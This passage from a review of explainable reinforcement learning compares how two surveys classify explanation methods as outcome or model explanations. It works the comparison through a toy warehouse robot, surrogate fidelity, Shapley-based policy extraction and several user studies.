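| **Hayes and Shah's question answering** | Outcome | Policy (readable decision problem) | Overall policy |
| **Contrasted futures** | Policy | Sequence | – |
| **Attention agent** | Policy | Action (saliency map) | – |
| Linear model U-trees | Model | Policy (surrogate) | – |
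| HIGHLIGHTS | Policy | Policy (summary) | Overall policy |
| Abstracted policy graphs | Policy | Policy (surrogate) | Overall policy |
| SARFA | Outcome | Action (saliency map) | – |
| Reward decomposition | Outcome | Action (expected reward) | – |
| Belief maps | Objectives | Action (expected sequence) | – |

Belief maps, the method of Yau and colleagues, are not among the 23 because Vouros treats them as explaining objectives, and Saulières has no category for that. Vouros also lists Huang and colleagues' work on teaching people a car's reward function under objectives, but Saulières lists it among policy summaries because people learn from clips of the car's driving.

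The dispute over contrasted futures is the easiest of the four to settle. Contrasted futures are outcome explanations of a sequence, so they fit Saulières's category better than Vouros's. The other three disputes have different causes.

### A tree or a path through it

Coppens and colleagues trained a network to play a Mario game and then fitted a soft decision tree to its choices. Each branching point multiplies every input by a learned weight, rather than testing one feature, and converts the sum into a probability of going left or right. When the input is a picture of the game, people can view the weights as a heat map of the pixels that matter at that point. Each end point holds a probability for every action. Deeper trees played more like the network but were harder to read.

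Saulières classifies this method by what the researchers built, which is a surrogate for the policy. Vouros classifies it by what he expects a user to look at. He describes it as giving "local only" interpretations, and his summary lists its content as the filters along the path that a state takes through the tree.

Vouros does not classify all trees this way. Linear model U-trees also imitate a trained network and can explain single decisions, for example by highlighting the pixels that affected a Q-value. Yet he classifies them as model explanation, perhaps because their creators proposed ways to extract general rules and rank features over the whole tree, while Coppens and colleagues emphasized the path. But a user could also examine a whole soft tree. One with four levels of branching has 15 heat maps and 16 end points, which would fit on a large sheet of paper.

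Vouros also doubts that the soft tree is faithful to the network. Each end point applies one set of probabilities to many states, so these may differ from the network's probabilities in any given state. That is a good reason to call the tree a poor explanation, but it doesn't make the explanation local.

Applying the test of changing the starting state to the tree and the path separately shows that each surveyor is right about one of them. The tree is a model explanation because it stays the same whatever state Mario is in, and the path, which changes with the state, is an outcome explanation.

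### One system that answers several questions

Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system to let people who work with robots ask about a robot's control program. The system monitors the program as it runs, using labels that programmers have attached to its actions and variables, and builds a statistical model of its behaviour. When someone asks a question, the system identifies the type of question and finds the relevant states. It then searches for a short description of those states in terms that people know and inserts it into a sentence template. Hayes and Shah tried the system on three robotics tasks, with controllers that included both trained agents and hand-written programs.

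The system accepts three types of question. For the warehouse robot, they could be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When does it charge? | When the battery is low or the aisle is blocked. |
| What does it do when the aisle is blocked? | It charges. |
| Why didn't it deliver just now? | Because the battery was low. It delivers when the battery is high and the aisle is clear. |

Vouros calls this outcome explanation because each answer concerns the agent's actions in a specific context, which he describes as a set of states. Baier and colleagues say the same work produces symbolic rules that summarize the overall policy. Saulières also places it at the policy level, but does so because the system groups states into sets that people can describe in words.

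Only the question about why the robot didn't deliver depends on its current state. The answer about charging is true wherever the robot starts, and since the robot has only two actions, it specifies the whole policy. The answer about blocked aisles covers just two of the four states and 7% of the robot's time, but it is also true from any starting state and is still about the policy. Vouros seems to have treated narrow scope as a sign of outcome explanation, even though his formula requires the current state as an input and the question about blocked aisles doesn't include one.

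The phrase "summarize the overall policy" overstates what the system does, because people learn only about what they ask. A manager who never thinks to ask about blocked aisles could use the system for months without learning what the robot does in them.

Neither label fits the whole system, because the kind of explanation depends on the question. The same is true of PolicyExplainer, a visual tool that answers "Why?", "Why not?" and "When?" and also displays the whole policy. Saulières lists it under policy. A later method by Domenech i Vila and colleagues answers three questions modelled on those of Hayes and Shah, but takes the answers from a graph of the agent's behaviour. Saulières also lists this method under policy, but with the surrogates, so the classification changes with what the researchers built even though the questions are almost the same.

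### Attention inside the agent

Mott and colleagues' agent plays Atari games with a network that must select information from the screen before it acts. At each step, the network uses its memory of the game so far to produce several queries. It compares each query with every location on the screen and gives more weight to the locations that match. It then uses the weighted information to calculate the next action. People can overlay the weights on the screen as a map.

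Vouros classifies this method as global policy explanation, while Saulières classifies it as explaining an action with a saliency map. The two surveys seem to have swapped criteria here. Vouros now classifies by what the researchers built, since the attention mechanism is part of the agent and works in every state, while Saulières classifies by what the user sees, a map of one frame.

Saulières's two decisions are nevertheless consistent if methods are classified by their main product. Coppens and colleagues produced a tree that stands in for the policy, while Mott and colleagues produced a map for each frame and an agent whose policy is still unreadable.

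It is harder to find a single rule behind Vouros's decisions. He treats another attention method, SSINet, as outcome explanation. SSINet takes a trained agent and learns to mask as much of the picture as possible without changing the agent's action. The part left visible counts as the evidence for that action. To a user, its maps look much like those of Mott and colleagues, and each map also applies to a single frame. The main difference is that SSINet adds the maps after training, but Vouros's division between outcome and model explanation is not supposed to depend on how an explanation originates.

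A better argument for his choice is that Mott and colleagues looked at many maps and made general claims about the policy, such as that it looks ahead along short routes. But each map still explains only one step. People inferred the general claims from studying the maps, and Atrey and colleagues showed for saliency maps in general that such claims need their own tests.

### Should a readable policy count only as policy explanation?

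Saulières explicitly classifies all readable policies as policy explanation, although they also explain single actions. The reason given is that their main result is a readable form of the policy, and the explanation of an action is "simply derived from it". The rule applies to 88 works, half of the policy category.

It works well for the warehouse robot's tree with two tests, because the path for a low battery explains the decision to charge. But the explanation of that one decision doesn't show what the robot does in the other states. The rule therefore reflects a real asymmetry, and it also gives each readable policy one obvious place.

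But 34 of the 88 works use surrogates, and a surrogate that explains the policy as a whole may not explain a particular action. When the battery is high and the aisle is blocked, the robot charges, but its one-test surrogate predicts delivery and can only give a reason for delivering.

Even when people can read the policy itself, they can't always use it to explain what the agent did. The other 54 works include 20 on hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy chooses among skills and each skill has its own policy. In a Minecraft agent by Shu and colleagues, the skills have names such as "Get object". A person can see which skill the agent chose and so explain why it went to fetch something. But if a neural network carries out the skill, the name doesn't explain why the agent turned left on the way.

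Some researchers also build a readable model mainly to explain single actions. Carbone (2020) and Løver and colleagues (2021) compared LIME and SHAP with linear model trees, which have a small linear formula at each leaf. The formula shows how much each feature influenced an action, and reading it takes less computation than running LIME or SHAP because the tree is already fitted. All three methods are used here to show how features influence an action, but under Saulières's rule the tree explains the policy, while LIME and SHAP explain the action.

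Elsewhere, Saulières lists some works under more than one category. Four papers that use SHAP appear under both policy and action. COViz, which shows what would have followed from a different action, appears among policy summaries, explanations by reward and explanations by future sequence. Saulières could have listed readable policies under more than one category too.

This choice makes researchers appear to have worked on policies about twice as much as on actions. At least four of the 88 works on readable policies are already counted among the 90 on actions, because they also use another method such as SHAP. If the rest were also counted as explaining actions, the total for actions would rise to about 174, almost the same as the total for policies.

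The small number of works on sequences also depends on the sorting rule. Saulières suggests that researchers have neglected sequences because they took their methods from work on classifiers, which make one decision at a time. But 13 works that summarize a policy with sequences are in the policy category, and 5 that explain an action by the sequences that may follow it are in the action category. Sorting by what users see would raise the count for sequences from 13 to about 30. Sequences would still be the smallest group, so Saulières's conclusion would still hold, but less strongly.

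### Classifying explanations instead of methods

Guidotti and colleagues originally defined outcome and model explanation as problems, and Vouros did the same for agents. One method can solve both problems, so surveys conflict when they sort methods by problem and put each method in only one category. Vouros makes an exception for a method by Huber and colleagues that adds saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS clips, listing it under both policy and outcome explanation.

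A survey could file methods by what they build, what they show, or which question they answer. The first rule is the easiest to check, because the paper describes what the method builds. The second matters most to someone designing a screen or a report. The third is closest to the definitions, which depend on whether someone has asked about a particular state. Under the third rule, the soft tree and the system of Hayes and Shah would each appear twice, and the attention maps once, under outcome explanation. The table would be longer, and filing would take some guesswork, since many authors never say which question they had in mind.

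The choice of classification also affects how a method is tested, so the soft tree could do well under one classification and badly under the other. Someone who followed Vouros's classification would compare the tree with SARFA, perhaps by asking people why Mario jumped in a certain frame. Someone who followed Saulières's would compare it with VIPER and ask people what Mario will do in frames they haven't seen. Saulières wants researchers to compare methods with the same target, so that developers can pick the best one for their problem. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as directly about explaining agents, only 55 compare their method with another one in terms of explanation, and only 55 include a user study.

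## What one kind of explanation reveals about the other

Saulières describes the explanation of an action as "derived from" a readable policy. This description relies on an inference from model explanation to outcome explanation, namely that anyone who has a correct account of the policy can explain each action. People make the opposite inference when they see explanations of enough single actions and conclude that they know how the agent decides in general. Both inferences work under certain conditions, but those conditions are often not met.

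### From outcomes to model

The inference from explained actions to the policy has three premises:

1. Each explanation is true of the agent.
2. Each explanation settles what the agent does in certain states, namely the state in question and any others that the explanation mentions.
3. Between them, the explanations settle every state.

If all three hold, the explanations determine the whole policy. But someone still has to put the list of settled states into a form people can understand before it counts as a model explanation.

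The warehouse robot has four states and two actions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. Suppose the worker asks why it went to charge when its battery was low and the aisle was clear, and gets a full answer, including what would have happened if either feature had been different.

| What the worker learns | States settled | Policies left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 16 |
| It charged with a low battery in a clear aisle. | 1 | 8 |
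| With a high battery, it would have delivered. | 2 | 4 |
| With a blocked aisle, it would still have charged. | 3 | 2 |

The two remaining policies differ only when the battery is high and the aisle is blocked. One is the robot's real policy, and the other is the surrogate with 98% fidelity, "charge if the battery is low, otherwise deliver". So a worker with a complete and correct explanation of this action cannot tell the robot's policy from the surrogate.

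A second explanation of this kind, for an action in any other state, would be enough for this robot. But the number of explanations needed grows quickly with the number of features. With n features that each have two values, an explanation that covers every change to a single feature determines the agent's action in n + 1 of the 2ⁿ states. For 20 features, that is 21 of 1,048,576 states, so covering them all would take at least 49,933 explanations. In practice, people replace the third premise with a guess that the agent acts similarly in similar states. Atrey and colleagues tested guesses of this sort about Breakout, and some were wrong.

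Explanations that don't mention other states narrow down the robot's policy even less. The robot's Shapley values for the same action are +0.62 for the battery and −0.02 for the aisle. If the robot followed the other remaining policy but divided its time between the states in the same way, they would be +0.63 and −0.01. In principle, the difference reveals what the robot does with a high battery in a blocked aisle, but nobody would notice it, and a small approximation error would hide it.

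### Choosing which actions to explain

Ribeiro and colleagues had the same problem with classifiers, because nobody has time to read an explanation of every prediction. Their method SP-LIME chooses a few explanations to represent the whole model. It first runs LIME on many inputs and gives each feature j an overall importance,

I_j = √(Σ |w_ij|)

where w_ij is the coefficient of feature j in the explanation of input i, and the sum runs over all the inputs. The *coverage* of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. SP-LIME adds explanations one at a time, always taking the one that increases coverage most, until it reaches the number that a person is willing to read.

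In the robot example, we can set a feature's coefficient to 1 if changing that feature alone would reverse the action, and to 0 otherwise. When the battery is high and the aisle is clear, the robot delivers, but changing either feature would make it charge. SP-LIME would pick the explanation for this state first because it is the only one that covers both features.

It also leaves two possible policies, but these differ in what the robot does when the battery is low and the aisle is blocked. Most people would probably guess correctly that the robot charges then, since either condition alone is enough to make it charge. The worker's explanation left a harder question open, because nothing in it suggests that the robot would charge with a high battery. A well-chosen explanation can therefore be more useful than another that rules out just as many policies.

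However, coverage counts features rather than states. Once an explanation includes the aisle, adding a state in which the aisle has the opposite effect does not increase SP-LIME's coverage.

Averaging explanations of single actions is another way to explain the policy. For the robot, the average size of the Shapley values is 0.44 for the battery and 0.06 for the aisle. The manager would learn that the battery usually matters far more than the aisle, but not that a blocked aisle is decisive when the battery is high, because the robot is rarely in that state.

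### From Shapley values to a policy

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, try to build a policy out of explanations. They argue that Shapley values do not enable people to reproduce or predict an agent's behaviour, even when the explanations cover many states. So they process the values further:

1. They run the trained agent and calculate the Shapley values for each recorded state. The values for one state form its *Shapley vector*, with one number per feature.
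2. They sort the vectors into as many groups as there are actions, using k-means, a standard method that groups nearby points.
3. For each pair of groups, they look for a boundary point that is about equally far from the centres of both.
4. They look up the recorded state that belongs to this vector.
5. They fit a linear function to the boundary states, and its sign determines the action.

For one agent that balances a pole on a cart, the result was

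f = −0.5x − 0.687v − 1.09θ − ω − 0.018

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, θ is the pole's angle and ω is the speed at which the angle changes. The rule is to push left if f is positive and right otherwise. When the pole leans to the right and is falling further, θ and ω are positive, which makes f negative unless the cart is far to the left or moving left fast. The cart then moves right, back under the pole.

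Li and colleagues extracted policies from three agents for this task, and all three earned the maximum reward of 500 in ten test episodes. On the mountain car task, two of the three extracted policies did better than the agents they came from. Such policies could be useful replacements for the agents but may not explain them accurately, because a policy that really performs better must act differently in some states. Li and colleagues compared rewards, not actions, so their tests don't show where the policies differ.

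The printed rules for those two mountain cars are also puzzling. One of them is f = 0.35x − v − 0.3. In the standard version of the task, the position x never exceeds 0.6 and the car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so f is always negative and the car always pushes right, which cannot get it out of the valley. The rule presumably applies to rescaled positions and velocities, in which case people need the scaling to use it.

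A more basic question is how much the explanations contribute. Li and colleagues rely on the fact that a state's Shapley values add up to the agent's action, written as a number, minus its average action:

Σ φᵢ = π(s) − average of π

Anyone who knows the average can therefore work out the action from the sum. But the researchers already knew the action, because they had to run the policy to calculate the values. The table applies this to the robot, with charging coded as 1 and delivering as 0, which makes the average 0.40.

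| Battery | Aisle | Value of battery | Value of aisle | Sum | Action | k-means group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Clear | +0.62 | −0.02 | +0.60 | Charge | A |
| Low | Blocked | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.60 | Charge | A |
| High | Clear | −0.36 | −0.04 | −0.40 | Deliver | B |
| High | Blocked | −0.18 | +0.78 | +0.60 | Charge | **B** |

The sums identify the action correctly in every state, but k-means compares whole vectors rather than their sums. It puts the state with a high battery and a blocked aisle in the same group as the only state where the robot delivers. A rule based on these groups would be "charge if the battery is low, otherwise deliver", which is the wrong one of the worker's two remaining policies.

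Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fix this step. They argue that distances between Shapley vectors are reliable with two actions but not with more, because one state may then lie close to several groups. The robot example shows that problems can arise even with two actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, they find a boundary point for each of the 36 pairs of groups and then check which action the trained policy would take in each of those states.

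Their decision trees for the game are easy to follow in structure, but a person watching the game couldn't tell what the tests in them mean. A network first reduces the screen to 16 numbers, and the trees test those numbers. One tree begins by checking whether "feature 12" is at most 14,173.283.

The latest version of this work, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), drops the boundary points. It trains the readable model on all the recorded states and actions, and uses Shapley values only to explain the agent's decisions. The method is now an ordinary case of mimicking, because the policy comes from the agent's actions and not from explanations of them.

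One Ms. Pac-Man agent took the same action in every recorded state, and its Shapley values were close to zero for every feature. These explanations are correct, because no feature affected the agent's choice, but someone could read thousands of them without learning which action the agent took.

### From model to outcome

The inference from an account of the policy to an explanation of one action also has three premises:

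1. The account gives the agent's real action in the state in question.
2. It is also right about the other states that the explanation mentions.
3. The features it cites are the ones that the agent's decision depends on.

A policy that is interpretable by design meets all three, because the account is the policy. A surrogate can fail any of them.

The robot's surrogate fails the first premise only when the battery is high and the aisle is blocked, but such failures can be very common for other agents. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman et al., AAMAS 2025) summarizes agents as graphs whose nodes are groups of similar states. For an agent that steers around obstacles, the graph predicted the agent's action 63% of the time. For other versions of the agent, some with added safety mechanisms, this fell to as low as 32%. In the worst case, about two out of three explanations based on the graph would concern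 an action the agent didn't take.

The second premise can fail even when the surrogate gets the action right. With a low battery in a blocked aisle, both the robot and the surrogate charge. The surrogate's rule implies that the robot would have delivered if its battery had been high, but the robot would still have charged because the aisle was blocked. For each state, the table shows whether the surrogate's action is right and whether its rule is right about the effect of changing either feature.

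| State | Share of time | Action | If the battery changed | If the aisle changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, clear | 33% | Right | Right | Right |
| Low, blocked | 5% | Right | **Wrong** | Right |
| High, clear | 60% | Right | Right | **Wrong** |
| High, blocked | 2% | **Wrong** | Right | Right |

The surrogate matches the robot's action 98% of the time but gives a fully correct explanation only 33% of the time. It is wrong about a single state, but that state also appears in the explanations of its two neighbours, where the robot spends 65% of its time. A company that reports fidelity to the robot's actions as evidence that its explanations are good could therefore badly overestimate their quality. It could instead measure the fidelity of the explanations by changing each feature and checking whether the agent and the surrogate still agree.

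The third premise is harder to check. Suppose the robot also has a warning light that comes on whenever its battery is low, and its network has learned to respond to the light and ignore the battery reading. A surrogate that tests the battery would agree with the robot in every state the robot meets, and so would all its counterfactuals about those states, but it would give the wrong reason. If the bulb failed, the robot would set off on a delivery with an almost empty battery. An engineer could discover this by covering the light, but not by collecting more records of normal work.

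Even an exact account of the policy leaves some questions about an action unanswered. If a stochastic policy selects charging with probability 0.7 in some state, the account explains why charging was likely, but not why the robot charged this time and delivered the last time, since the difference was chance. The policy also doesn't contain the robot's objectives, so a worker who asks what purpose charging served needs to know about the reward as well.

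### Studies that gave people both kinds

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues ran what they believe was the first user study to combine local and global explanations of reinforcement learning agents. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned the normal game score, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

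The researchers recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups. Everyone watched summaries made up of five clips. Two groups saw clips chosen at random, and the other two saw important moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. One group in each pair also saw a saliency map overlaid in green on the picture. No group saw saliency maps alone, because each map applies to a particular state and someone has to decide which states to show.

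In the first task, people described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that were most important to it, such as power pills or ghosts. They gained points for objects on a list the researchers had made in advance and lost points for others. In the second task, they saw two agents at a time and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf.

| | Random clips | Random clips and maps | Important clips | Important clips and maps |
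|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object score | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Huber and colleagues report effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations, r. If every person in one group is paired with every person in the other, r is the share of pairs in which the first person scored higher minus the share in which the second did. Choosing important clips raised the object score both without maps (r = 0.34, p = 0.008) and with them (r = 0.58, p = 0.00003). It also helped people choose the better agent, but this effect was significant only without maps (r = 0.30, p = 0.014; with maps, r = 0.13, p = 0.18).

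Adding saliency maps had no significant benefit in either task. The strongest signs of a benefit were in choosing between agents after random clips (r = 0.21, p = 0.062) and in written descriptions of strategy after important clips (r = 0.20, p = 0.088). With random clips, the maps seem to have made the object scores worse. The researchers tested only for an improvement (p = 0.965), but a test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.04.

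These tasks suited summaries better than saliency maps. The objects counted as correct were largely based on what each agent earned rewards for, and clips show an agent pursuing those things. A saliency map shows which parts of the screen affected an action, and these need not be the agent's goals. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what an agent's reasoning truly relies on, so the study could not test whether the maps taught people something correct about it. People who saw maps did mention more often that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man. Participants never had to explain why an agent took a particular action, which saliency maps are supposed to help with, or predict what it would do in a new situation.

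*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) repeated the design with reward decomposition in place of saliency maps. After excluding careless answers, the study had 127 participants for a motorway task and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. Each agent had its own priorities; one driver, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said whether the agent preferred one, and which, or was indifferent.

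Reward decomposition improved the answers in both settings, however the researchers chose the states (p between 0.014 and 0.018 on the motorway, and below 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man). Without reward decomposition, important clips worked better than random ones in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the motorway. The combination was not significantly better than reward decomposition with random states. Septon and colleagues give no effect sizes, but they report averages for the driver that preferred speed to lane changes. People were right about it 55% of the time with both kinds of explanation, 44% with reward decomposition and random states, 26% with important clips and 18% with random clips. The uncertainty ranges for the top two figures overlap (41% to 69% and 34% to 54%), so this is only weak evidence that the combination helps with close comparisons.

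The results show that people can learn something general about an agent from explanations of five or eight single decisions. But they learned the agent's priorities among rewards, and the charts displayed those rewards. Septon and colleagues concede that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. In Ms. Pac-Man, they had also worked out the agents' true preferences partly from Q-values, the numbers the charts were based on. Someone who named the tallest bar would often have been right about an agent's priorities without being able to predict a single move. The groups with charts also saw still images while the others watched videos, which weakens the comparison.

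Shefin and colleagues tested the two kinds of explanation separately and together. An attacker interfered with the agent, which in some cases had a safety mechanism. The 270 participants saw the expected reward and risk at particular steps, a graph of the policy, or a graph with the rewards and risks added. They then said what the agent would do in a dangerous state, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

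| Correct answers | Single steps | Graph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 48% | 60% | 60% |
| Safety mechanism | 69% | 74% | 77% |

These questions are closer to what explanations are for, since they cover both an agent's reasons and its future behaviour. Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination was the most effective. However, it did no better than the graph alone when the agent had no safety mechanism, and with about 90 people per type of explanation, a difference of three or four percentage points could easily be chance. When people had to pick the safer of two agents, the combination sometimes did worse than the graph alone. For one safety mechanism, 25 of 30 people chose correctly with the graph and 21 of 30 with both.

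### Who needs which kind

*xSRL* lists requirements for explanation methods meant to make agents safer. Shefin and colleagues ask for explanations of the whole policy, especially for users who know little about reinforcement learning, and for explanations of the agent's reasoning at particular steps. They combine the two kinds because they expect people to understand an agent's safety better with both than with either alone. They also ask for plain language, tests of fidelity, and an account of how decisions change when someone attacks the agent. They want explanations to help developers debug and repair an agent as well as help users trust it.

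An *operator* works alongside the agent and may have to take over from it. Vouros argues that operators need to understand both the overall policy and specific decisions, particularly surprising ones. An operator cannot study a decision tree while a car is drifting out of its lane, so they have to learn the policy beforehand and need a short outcome explanation at that moment.

A *developer* usually starts with a failure. An outcome explanation may show what went wrong in one state, and a model explanation helps find other states with the same fault. Vouros adds that developers need to see an algorithm's inner workings, which is the task of model inspection. Shefin and colleagues show how a developer might use their graph. They found the groups of states with the highest estimated risk and forced the agent to take harmful actions in half of those states, which reduced its safety by about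 72%. To repair the agent, they added a second policy, trained only for safety, that takes over whenever an action's estimated risk exceeds a limit.

An *auditor* has to judge behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so a set of explained actions is not enough unless the auditor knows which states it does not cover. A surrogate covers every state, but the robot's surrogate was wrong in the state its designers would be most likely to overlook. The auditor therefore needs both a model explanation and a way to check it by running the agent.

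A *person affected by a decision* mostly needs an outcome explanation, and it has to come from the agent that made the decision. Suppose a customer's parcel is late because the robot met a blocked aisle and went to charge with a high battery. The company's 98% surrogate cannot explain this, however well it describes the robot's ordinary work. It would help the customer more if someone tested the robot in the same state with the aisle clear and saw that it delivers. If the customer also suspects that the robot treats some people's parcels worse than others', explaining this one trip won't settle the question, because it is about the policy. The customer will probably need an auditor to answer it.
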